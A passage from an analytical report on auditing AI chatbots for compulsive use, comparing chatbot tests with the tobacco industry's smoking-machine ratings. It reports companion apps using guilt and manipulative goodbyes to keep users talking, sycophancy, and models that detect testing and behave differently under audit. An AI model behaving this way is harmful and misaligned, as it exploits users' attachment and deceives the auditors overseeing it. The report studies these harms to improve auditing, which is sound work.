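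Failed attempts to cut down are harder to dismiss than regret alone, because the person has acted on the regret. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and Liang, 2026) analyzes 334 Reddit entries in which people described addictive chatbot use. It reports symptoms that match the research on addiction, and three patterns: escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", or compulsive questioning. The last could easily happen with an ordinary AI assistant. The entries show that some people feel unable to stop, but not how many, because the researchers drew them from forums where such people discuss the problem.

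People can also fail to leave for reasons other than craving. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described feeling pressure to protect the bond and to stay or return. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Guilt may interest an auditor more than craving, because it points to something specific that the chatbot does.

### How economists measure self-control

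Allcott, Gentzkow and Song wanted evidence that did not depend on what people say about themselves. They define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using a product today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and a self-control problem means that people use it more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. A habit alone may be harmless, since someone who practises the piano every day also finds it easier to continue.

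In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe their 2020 experiment with the same 2,000 or so people. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomized two treatments separately.

To measure habit, they paid one group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. This lasting difference is a sign of habit.

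To measure self-control, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the time-limit tool for three weeks. People who always do what they planned would have no reason to pay to restrict themselves.

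The 22 minutes understate the problem, because each extra minute of use also strengthens the habit. When the researchers included both effects in an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems caused 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent of the total. Habit accounts for about 26 of those minutes, an estimate that depends on the model's assumptions, including that habits fade at a steady rate. The researchers also recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the pandemic. Their surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably reduced use more than a limit buried in a settings menu would have.

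Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

People can use a product too much without being harmed by it. The payments raised an index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the gain came from better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost $4.62 per person over three weeks, but they also cite estimates that a single social media platform can be worth $50 billion or more a year to its American users.

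An auditor could run a similar experiment on a chatbot, but minutes might be the wrong thing to limit, because someone may want unlimited help with spreadsheets and no conversations with an AI companion after midnight. The method also misses people who do not recognize their problem. In the 2020 experiment, the control group kept underestimating its future use, by about 4 percent on average.

Asking people whether they would pay to limit their use of a product is more useful than asking how much money they would accept to give it up. A contented user and a compulsive one might both demand a high price to quit, but only the compulsive user has much reason to pay for a limit.

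### Heavy use and loneliness

People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier, but it is hard to tell which causes which. The best-known evidence is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

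Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable with other people and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much time people spent, so this is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps but doesn't account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week, and who then became lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

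The differences between the randomized groups were small. Compared with text, the neutral and engaging voices had coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and −0.07 and −0.11 for emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. These estimates of the chatbots' effects may be biased because the analysis held daily usage time constant, although the type of chatbot had changed it. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

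Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so an auditor can learn little from the trial about someone who spends an hour and a half on Character.AI.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed more committed users over a longer period, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed intensely engaged reported lower well-being, and statistically this was mainly linked to spending less time with others in person. These indirect links were small, with standardized coefficients of about −0.02. The second survey measured engagement, time with others and well-being at the same time, so the results would look much the same if people had lost friends first and then turned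 to the chatbot.

### Relief without lasting benefit

Experiments give better evidence that AI companions help, at least briefly. De Freitas reviews several, including some from De Freitas's own research group, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another experiment, texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

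These benefits are real, and an audit that ignored them would be unfair. But auditors cannot tell from momentary relief whether use is compulsive, because cigarettes also give smokers relief.

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting change. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The researchers also checked four weeks later who was still using Replika or playing the games, and De Freitas notes that the word games were more habit-forming. This is a reason not to assume that companion chatbots are addictive, though people who seek one out may respond differently from people assigned to one.

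*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This narrow interval is good evidence that a month of warmth made little difference on average, but the result does not compare using a chatbot with not using one.

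The researchers also separated liking from wanting. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. But people with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. Wanting a product more while enjoying it less is a better sign of compulsion than high use. Short A/B tests could miss this pattern because they would measure a warm chatbot when its appeal is greatest.

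Kirk and colleagues report that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is below the 28 percent or so expected by chance if the two trends were unrelated, since 68 percent wanted it more over time and 41 percent liked it less. The randomized comparison is stronger evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

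What people choose can also differ from what leaves them satisfied. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent preferred the sycophantic one. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they did not spend less time with other people. Different people took part in the two studies, so the results cannot show that anyone chose the chatbot that made them less satisfied, but they are a good reason not to treat preference as proof that a chatbot is good for its users.

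### Taking the chatbot away

A randomized break tests how a product affects people who already use it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and had them give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

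Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that took the long break, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. That group also saw more people in person. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of an AI assistant can make people lonelier, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. The groups may also no longer have been comparable by the end, because 86 percent of the long-break group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the others. The researchers accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

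People who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer benefited more from the break, but how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT made no difference. An auditor who used daily minutes to measure harm would therefore have looked at the wrong users.

The result also shows that a product can work against someone's interest without compulsion. About 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. ChatGPT had made these small conversations unnecessary, so they had been going without them, even though they had not lost control of their use.

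Zhao and colleagues also provide a rough test of habit formation. Two weeks after the break, the long-break group reported using AI less than the control group did. But among the participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly. An auditor should therefore collect usage logs as well as ask people how much they use a product.

Later well-being is closest to what an auditor ultimately cares about, but it is slow to measure and many other things affect it. The usual questionnaires may also miss gradual damage. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that even if AI use does not make people lonely in the short term, spending less time with others may harm their ability to connect in the long run.

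### Is "addiction" the right word?

Unlike nicotine, a chatbot puts nothing into the user's body, and there is no agreed unit of dose. A minute of voice is not equivalent to a minute of text, and counting minutes doesn't measure how warm or flattering the replies are. When Kirk and colleagues varied warmth in measured steps, attachment was greatest at a moderate level and fell at the highest, whereas a larger dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence.

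Chatbot addiction is not an established diagnosis. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but has no such diagnosis for social media or chatbots. Gambling disorder shows that addiction does not require a drug, but it does not show that chatbots cause addiction.

Philip Morris's research makes the difference from nicotine look smaller. Elias and colleagues describe a 1995 presentation in which company scientists said that quitting was "not simply a matter of replacing the nicotine". Between 2000 and 2005 the company convened three groups of scientists to study why people smoke. One group concluded that nicotine alone could cause dependence in 2 to 50 percent of users, a range so wide that it mostly shows how uncertain the group was. Company scientists also studied "chippers", people who smoke a few cigarettes on most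 days for years without becoming dependent, and estimated that they could make up a quarter of smokers. If the company was right, people can use even an addictive product regularly without compulsion, and the setting and the smoker's state of mind strongly influence whether use becomes compulsive.

Philip Morris had reasons to prefer this view. The 1995 presentation dates from its dispute with the FDA over nicotine, and senior company lawyers received a later document making a similar argument. However, the scientists still held this view after the company publicly accepted in 2000 that smoking was addictive, which makes it more credible. The files support looking for psychological and social causes of compulsive chatbot use, but they cannot show that those causes would be strong enough to produce it without a drug.

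The argument over the word "addiction" is partly about legal responsibility. A memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, warned that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". The lawyer interviewed in Psychiatric Times' *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* (2026) expects social media companies' experts to argue for a narrow definition of addiction and emphasize personal choice and users' earlier problems.

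An auditor can avoid much of this argument by testing whether people would choose in advance not to have a design feature, even though they use it in the moment. Allcott and colleagues call such a feature addictive. A feature that people would choose to keep is merely engaging. This distinction requires no diagnosis and applies equally well to an AI companion's messages begging users to stay and to a notification at midnight.

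### What an auditor could measure now

An outside auditor could already recruit a chatbot's users, ask how much they would ideally use it, and offer a random half of them a tool for setting limits. A separate random group could take a two-week break. The auditor would then compare the groups' loneliness, time with other people and exported usage logs. None of this needs the company's permission, but the auditor would need more participants to detect smaller effects.

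For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

where n is the number of people in each group who finish. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Measuring people before the trial as well improves precision. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between their scores before and after.

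| People finishing in each group | Smallest detectable effect | With a measurement before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The Replika trial was about the same size as the one in the first row, so its null result rules out little. Studies of breaks from social media suggest what size of effect to expect. Allcott and colleagues cite one study in which a four-week break from Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a later study of Facebook and Instagram that found an improvement of about 0.05.

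To detect an effect of 0.10, an auditor would need about 800 people in each group to finish the study, or roughly 2,000 recruits in total if a fifth dropped out. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, participant payments would total about $130,000, which a university or regulator could afford.

Such a trial could still miss serious harm to a small minority. Suppose a chatbot lowered the well-being of 2 percent of its users by a full standard deviation and did nothing to the rest. The average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each group, or about 20,000 if their well-being was also measured before the trial. An auditor could detect the harm more easily by recruiting people likely to be vulnerable, such as those who had already tried to quit, but would have to guess correctly who was vulnerable.

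A break also tests the whole product, so it cannot identify which feature is responsible. An auditor who wants to identify the feature has to give different versions to different people. Researchers can do this with chatbots they build themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did, but only the company can randomly assign its users to versions of its product.

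## Testing from outside: smoking machines and chatbot tests

An auditor who cannot assign a company's users to different versions of its product can still buy the product and test it with an ordinary customer's access. The US government accepted this kind of outside test for cigarettes from 1966 to 2008, and the results misled smokers about how much tar and nicotine they were inhaling.

### The smoking machine

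In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, told cigarette makers that they could publish tar and nicotine figures if a standard machine test supported them. Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney (2001) describe the test in *Cigarette Design*. The machine draws a 35-milliliter puff over two seconds, once a minute. It stops at a fixed butt length, which on a filtered cigarette is 3 millimeters short of the paper wrapped around the filter. Industry researchers chose the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size.

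The FTC wanted figures that let people compare brands, at a time when most health officials believed that less tar meant less cancer. It never expected the machine to reproduce human smoking, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2008). But a fixed test ranks products correctly only if people use them all in roughly the same way, and smokers changed how they smoked to suit the brand.

Between 1968 and 1997, the average machine-measured yield of cigarettes sold in the United States fell from 21.6 to 12.0 milligrams of tar and from 1.35 to 0.89 milligrams of nicotine. Some of the design changes behind these reductions hardly limited what a person could inhale. A longer wrap around the filter made the machine stop sooner, but a smoker could still burn the tobacco underneath it. Faster-burning paper meant that the machine, which puffed once a minute, took fewer puffs, but a smoker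 could puff more often. The brands with the lowest nicotine rating, 0.1 milligrams, still had between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams in the tobacco, compared with 10.2 in the average American brand.

### Ventilation and bigger puffs

The most important change was filter ventilation through a ring of air holes, usually 11 to 15 millimeters from the mouth end. Among 32 American brands, the share of a puff that was air from such holes ranged from 0 to 83 percent.

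The effect on the machine is simple to work out. If a fraction d of each puff is air, a 35-milliliter puff contains 35 × (1 − d) milliliters of undiluted smoke. A smoker who wants as much smoke as an unventilated cigarette would give has to draw 35 / (1 − d) milliliters instead. For four brands that Kozlowski and colleagues discuss, this gives:

| Brand | Air in each puff | Smoke in a machine puff | Puff needed to make up for the air |
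|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 30 ml | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 27 ml | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 40% | 21 ml | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 6 ml | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, smokers took an average puff of 43 milliliters about every 34 seconds. A Marlboro Lights smoker could therefore cancel out the ventilation with an almost ordinary puff. The ventilation holes made this easier by reducing the effort of drawing on the cigarette and making the smoke less harsh. A Carlton smoker would have needed a 206-milliliter puff, which nobody takes, and so had to compensate in another way.

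In 1994 R.J. Reynolds tested heavily ventilated cigarettes that gave 0.11 milligrams of nicotine on the standard routine. With larger, more frequent puffs of 50 milliliters every 30 seconds, the same designs gave 0.53 or 0.67 milligrams, depending on the shape of the openings. The machine drew about 2.9 times as much volume per minute but collected five to six times as much nicotine. The smoke must have become stronger, probably because a faster draw pulls in relatively less air through the ventilation holes and makes the filter less efficient.

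Smokers could also cover the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing they were there. When researchers taped over half the holes of a cigarette rated at about 4 milligrams of tar, its machine yield rose from 4.4 to 7.0 milligrams. Taping all of them raised it to 12.6 milligrams.

Researchers disagree about how many smokers blocked the filter holes. Independent researchers judged from tar stains that smokers had blocked at least some holes on 58 percent of 135 ultra-light filters. Industry scientists looked for traces of saliva on 900 British filters and put the figure at 15 percent, but saliva does not reveal blocking by fingers. Blocking was also more common on some brands than the industry's averages showed. In a Swiss study by BAT, 43 percent of lip marks on a 1-milligram cigarette extended past the holes, compared with 22 percent on a full-strength one.

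Smokers of the popular "light" brands could get what they wanted from bigger and more frequent puffs, and covering the filter holes mostly does not explain how much smoke they took in. When researchers measured carbon monoxide in smokers' breath, covering the holes with the lips raised exposure by 239 percent for Carlton but had no significant effect for two kinds of Virginia Slims. Covering them with the fingers made no difference for Marlboro Lights.

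Measurements of smokers show that the ratings were a poor guide to their exposure. Hecht's *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens* reports no significant differences between smokers of regular, light and ultra-light cigarettes in urine markers of nicotine and of two kinds of lung carcinogen. Among the 149 people whose brands had a known tar rating, the rating did not correlate with any of the markers. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* cites a similar result from American national surveys between 2007 and 2012, in which a nicotine marker did not differ by tar group.

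The ratings may have harmed smokers as well as failing to inform them, because many switched to low-tar brands out of concern for their health. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) suggests these cigarettes may be partly responsible for an increase in lung cancer among long-term smokers who switched.

### What the companies knew about the test

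Cigarette companies had noticed compensation by the mid-1970s. A Philip Morris researcher reported in 1975 that Marlboro smokers took in no less smoke when they smoked Marlboro Lights. In 1978 a BAT scientist, D. E. Creighton, wrote that most habitual smokers compensate when they change to a lower-yield brand, and that this was a reason to question the official advice to switch.

BAT staff also discussed exploiting the test. A 1977 list of questions includes "should we 'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables?", meaning the official rankings of brands by yield. A 1984 paper states, "Irrespective of the ethics involved, we should develop alternative designs" that let smokers get much more than the machine did. The company called such cigarettes "elastic". Creighton told marketers about a prototype filter that measured about 1 milligram of tar on the machine, although people who tried the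 cigarette found it too strong. BAT's scientists had tested it with 35- and 50-milliliter puffs, and the yield rose by a larger proportion than the puff volume.

These papers show knowledge and research aims, but Brown & Williamson also sold an elastic cigarette, called Barclay. Its filter carried air through plastic channels that a smoker's lips could easily crush or cover. Rival manufacturers complained to the FTC that Barclay, rated at 1 milligram, delivered far more, and in 1985 a federal court agreed that the standard test could not properly rate it. Competitors had the laboratories to find the problem and a commercial reason to report it.

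The best case for the companies comes from a 1974 Philip Morris memo. It argued that there was no moral duty to tell the FTC that some smokers got more tar than the rating, because the health department plainly knew that intake varied and scientists had published papers on it. That is a fair point about concealment from the government, but a poor defence of using the rating to sell cigarettes, since most smokers did not know that the filters had holes.

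### Replacing the test

Independent researchers began publishing evidence on blocked ventilation holes in 1980, but the FTC kept its guidance for another 28 years. It proposed changes to the test in 1997. Cigarette companies argued for keeping the existing method, and health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The FTC withdrew the guidance on November 26, 2008, over the objections of all four major American manufacturers. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would measure its cigarettes in its own way. The warning was self-interested but had some merit, because companies without an agreed test can each choose the one that makes their own product look best.

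*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* called the withdrawal only a first step. European law still caps machine-measured tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and manufacturers rely heavily on filter ventilation to comply. *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations* describes how companies replaced banned words such as "light" with "smooth" and paler packs. Ventilation holes in the filter support that message even without words, because diluted smoke feels milder.

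One obvious fix is to make the machine smoke harder. In 1983 a Canadian team led by Rickert tested 28 ventilated brands with 48-milliliter puffs every 44 seconds, first with the holes open and then with half of them taped. Taping raised nicotine by 0.22 milligrams, or 130 percent, in the lowest-tar group, and by 0.43 milligrams, or 36 percent, in the lights. Those figures imply that the lights yielded about seven times as much nicotine as the lowest-tar brands with the holes open, and about four times as much with half of them taped. Taping narrowed the gap, but Hecht's study of urine samples found no significant gap.

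No single test routine could have closed the gap correctly, because how much smokers compensate depends on both the cigarette and the person. Taping half the ventilation holes exaggerates what most smokers of light cigarettes do and may understate what some Carlton smokers do. The few people who choose the weakest brands because they need little nicotine don't smoke them harder. Designers can also tailor cigarettes to any published routine.

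The difference between a cigarette's results under two puffing routines is more informative than either result alone. A cigarette that yields five times as much nicotine under harder puffing is elastic, whatever its official rating. Any laboratory could have found this without company documents, but the comparison would not have shown whether the maker intended it.

Smoking-machine measurements need careful reading even when they count against the companies. The FDA had used official yields to show that nicotine rose after 1982 while tar fell. In the yearly averages that Kozlowski and colleagues reproduce, nicotine rose from 0.89 milligrams in 1982 to 0.96 in 1989, then fell to 0.87 by 1995. Tar did fall relative to nicotine over the whole period, but that ratio also depends on how the machine smokes. For the brand Now, R.J. Reynolds measured 8.3 parts of tar to one of nicotine on the standard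 routine and 11.0 with bigger, faster puffs.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Most outside tests of chatbots send a fixed set of messages and score the replies. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used this method to test how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with an app and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two people judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

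| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent. Flourish is a wellness app included as a contrast. About a third of the manipulative replies reproached the user for leaving so soon. Others suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinted at something the user would miss, or pressed for an answer. In 13 percent, the chatbot described holding the user back, for instance by the arm.

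Chai had the lowest share of the five, although its researchers had openly optimized it for engagement. Whether a chatbot tries to keep users from leaving is therefore a poor measure of engagement optimization in general, since a company can also increase retention by choosing more appealing replies throughout the conversation.

The audit also does not show where the behavior came from. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and a possessive reply may come from a dramatic character description or from fiction in the training data. The Flourish app gave no such replies in 200 trials, so its true rate is probably below 1.5 percent. This result makes it harder for the other companies to call the behavior unavoidable, but it does not show that they intended it.

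De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. In their experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then said goodbye, and the researchers randomly varied its reply. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. The other four tactics produced between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. The largest effect was a sixteenfold increase in messages, but from a very low base, and it added only 82 seconds.

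The reasons people stayed are more troubling than how long they stayed. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, statistically accounted for the extra messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75 percent of the people in them repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. This comes close to the self-control problem that economists look for.

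This evidence still covers only one conversation between a paid participant and an unfamiliar chatbot. It cannot show that manipulative goodbyes increase use over months, and they might reduce it. In a separate experiment, people who read the reply about grabbing the user's arm rated their intention to quit the app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hint of something left unsaid did not raise that intention. A company that watched only its cancellation rate would have reason to remove the crude tactics and keep the hint, which was the most effective. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk on the same research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect on people who suspect manipulation.

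In the data sets that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell. If the audited apps were similar, they would respond manipulatively to a farewell in roughly 4 to 9 percent of conversations. The rate would be higher for heavy users, because longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell.

### Whether a follow-up question is a bad sign

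A benchmark can cover more kinds of behavior than a single scripted goodbye. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA* from 53 detailed Reddit posts by people who described companionship with a chatbot. They used the posts to derive a list of behaviors, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three language models write example messages. The benchmark has 368 messages covering 31 behaviors.

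A reply counts as reinforcing companionship if, for example, it flatters the user, claims human feelings, encourages the user to keep talking or presents the chatbot as better than people. It counts as maintaining boundaries if it points the user to other people or states the chatbot's limits. Kaffee and colleagues adapted some of these labels from DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues for detecting manipulative design in chatbots generally.

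The tests covered Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4. Newer models have since replaced all four. Reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-setting ones in every model. In one test message, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Gemma replied that this meant "so much" to it. Claude also expressed gratitude, but encouraged the user to look after human relationships too.

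The messages invite warmth, so a warm reply is not necessarily bad. The benchmark measures a style that could encourage attachment, but not whether it does. In the large British trial with versions of Llama, a month of greater warmth had no average effect on emotional health. A company could also score well by making its chatbot cold, which might not help a grieving user.

INTIMA treats follow-up questions as a possible way of keeping the user talking. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as closer to a safeguard, because a question can make an upset person reconsider. The study covers about 47,000 turns of real conversation. Some came from 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that remembered earlier sessions, and the rest came from conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users.

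The researchers had a language model sort each user message into one of five types, such as distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed choices, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30). Replika tended to ask questions and offer care. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, and increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere instead of challenging what they said.

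One would not expect this from a chatbot trained simply to prolong conversations. Such a chatbot should keep asking questions, and a referral may send the user away. The change could have a harmless cause, since a chatbot with memory has less need to ask. But Chu and colleagues see it as a loss, because there is less in the conversation that might interrupt a distressed user's spiral. A chatbot can serve a user badly even if it wasn't trained to prolong conversations.

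An auditor cannot settle this by counting questions alone, and should score what each question leads the user towards. If a user has quarrelled with their sister, a chatbot might ask "Have you told her that?" or "What else has she done to you?" Both are follow-up questions, but the first might prompt the user to leave the chatbot and talk to the sister.

The study followed only GPT-4.1 over time, and with a minimal system prompt, so it did not test ChatGPT as a product. Its comparisons between apps mix differences in the chatbots with differences in their users. The decline in questions is the better supported of the two trends, because the automatic labelling found about 80 percent of questions but only about a third of boundaries, challenges and referrals. Chu and colleagues caution that their method cannot recover a company's training objective.

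### Asking the chatbot or its users

Asking a chatbot how it works would be a convenient way to audit it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked a companion's descriptions of itself against its records. They had built the companion, Lita, and nine colleagues used it at work for about a month. Lita stored facts about each person, a model of that person's habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing.

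Two of these three kinds of memory never accumulated anything as designed. The software compared new entries with old ones by splitting the text at spaces, which Japanese does not put between words, so it never detected a match. It discarded 73.6 percent of its observations about users' habits.

Nobody noticed from the conversations that Lita's store of users' interests was broken. Users rated its understanding of their interests at about the midpoint of the scale. They rated its recall above the midpoint, which was fair because the memory for facts worked. They were more sceptical of claims about the relationship. Agreement was 72 percent for statements about Lita's style, but only 22 percent for statements about such things as being changed by its users.

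Nine colleagues of the developers are too few to show how people generally judge companions. But people used the chatbot for weeks without noticing that a mechanism was broken, and the chatbot's own account concealed the fault, though no one intended to deceive. An outside auditor should give little weight to a chatbot's statements about whether it was built to keep people talking. Ikeda and Ishikawa needed the source code and logs to find the fault, so theirs was an inside audit.

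### The gap between the test and ordinary use

The outside tests share the smoking machine's weakness, which is that they measure the product under test conditions and not as people use it.

| Study | Contact with the chatbot | Memory of earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, app audit | Four exchanges and a goodbye | None, by design |
| Kaffee and colleagues | One message | None |
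| Chu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Weekly for four weeks | Yes |
| Chu and colleagues, donated conversations | Half of them 30 turns or fewer | Not recorded |

De Freitas and colleagues opened new accounts or fresh conversations so that one test could not affect the next. But this excludes anything the app might learn about a particular user, such as that she always stays when its messages sound hurt. A chatbot can also treat a small group of users differently, as one did in the simulated therapy sessions of Williams and colleagues, and an auditor with an ordinary profile would see only its good behavior.

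Short tests miss the people who use chatbots most. The donated Replika conversations had a median length of 30 turns but an average of 564, because a few were extremely long. A test of four exchanges is not far from the length of a typical conversation in that collection, but it is much shorter than the conversations that contain most of the turns. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint of something left unsaid worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes, but neither is long for someone who talks to a companion every evening.

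The product may also change after the test, as a cigarette's recipe could under an unchanged brand name. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about three days of fully releasing it. An auditor who tested ChatGPT on one random day each month would have had about a one in ten chance of testing the update while it was fully released. During an A/B test, the auditor's account may also have a different version from most users' accounts.

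Some recent models can detect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute discussed in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), so good behavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Building a better outside test

An auditor could test an app under light and heavy use, the same comparison that exposed elastic cigarettes. One set of simulated users might talk to the app for ten minutes a day and another for ninety, both for a month, with all of them saying goodbye in the same words each week. Suppose the app urged light users to stay after 20 percent of their goodbyes and heavy users after 50 percent. The auditor would learn more from the 30-point difference than from either figure, and would have missed it by testing only new accounts.

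The same setup can test for personalization if the auditor varies one detail at a time. Two simulated users could send identical messages, except that one mentions living alone. If that user gets more pleading messages from the app, the detail is the likely cause. The auditor still has to guess which details matter. A language model playing a lonely person may also respond to pleading quite differently from a real one, so simulated users are better for studying the app's behavior than its effect on people.

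Donated conversations supply the real people. They can contain months of use, with the memory and personalization that a new account lacks. But donors decide what to hand over, and they may leave out the conversations that embarrass them. The donations also shrink quickly. Chu and colleagues started with 553 from Character.AI and Replika and kept 145 after removing short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's life. An auditor could reduce the selection by recruiting people first and asking for their complete history, with a way to remove names. (Whether the law can oblige a company to provide such data is a separate matter.)

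To catch updates, an auditor has to repeat the test often and with enough conversations to tell a real change from chance. For two rounds of n conversations each, the smallest change that the auditor can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of manipulative replies at the start. For Character.AI, p was 0.265. With 200 conversations in each round, the formula gives 12 percentage points, so the auditor could detect a rise from 26.5 to about 39 percent but would often miss a smaller one. With 1,000 conversations the threshold falls to between 5 and 6 points. Automated daily testing could reach that number within a week, if the app permits automated accounts. The auditor should keep some of the test messages secret and replace them from time to time, since a company can train a model to do well on any published list.

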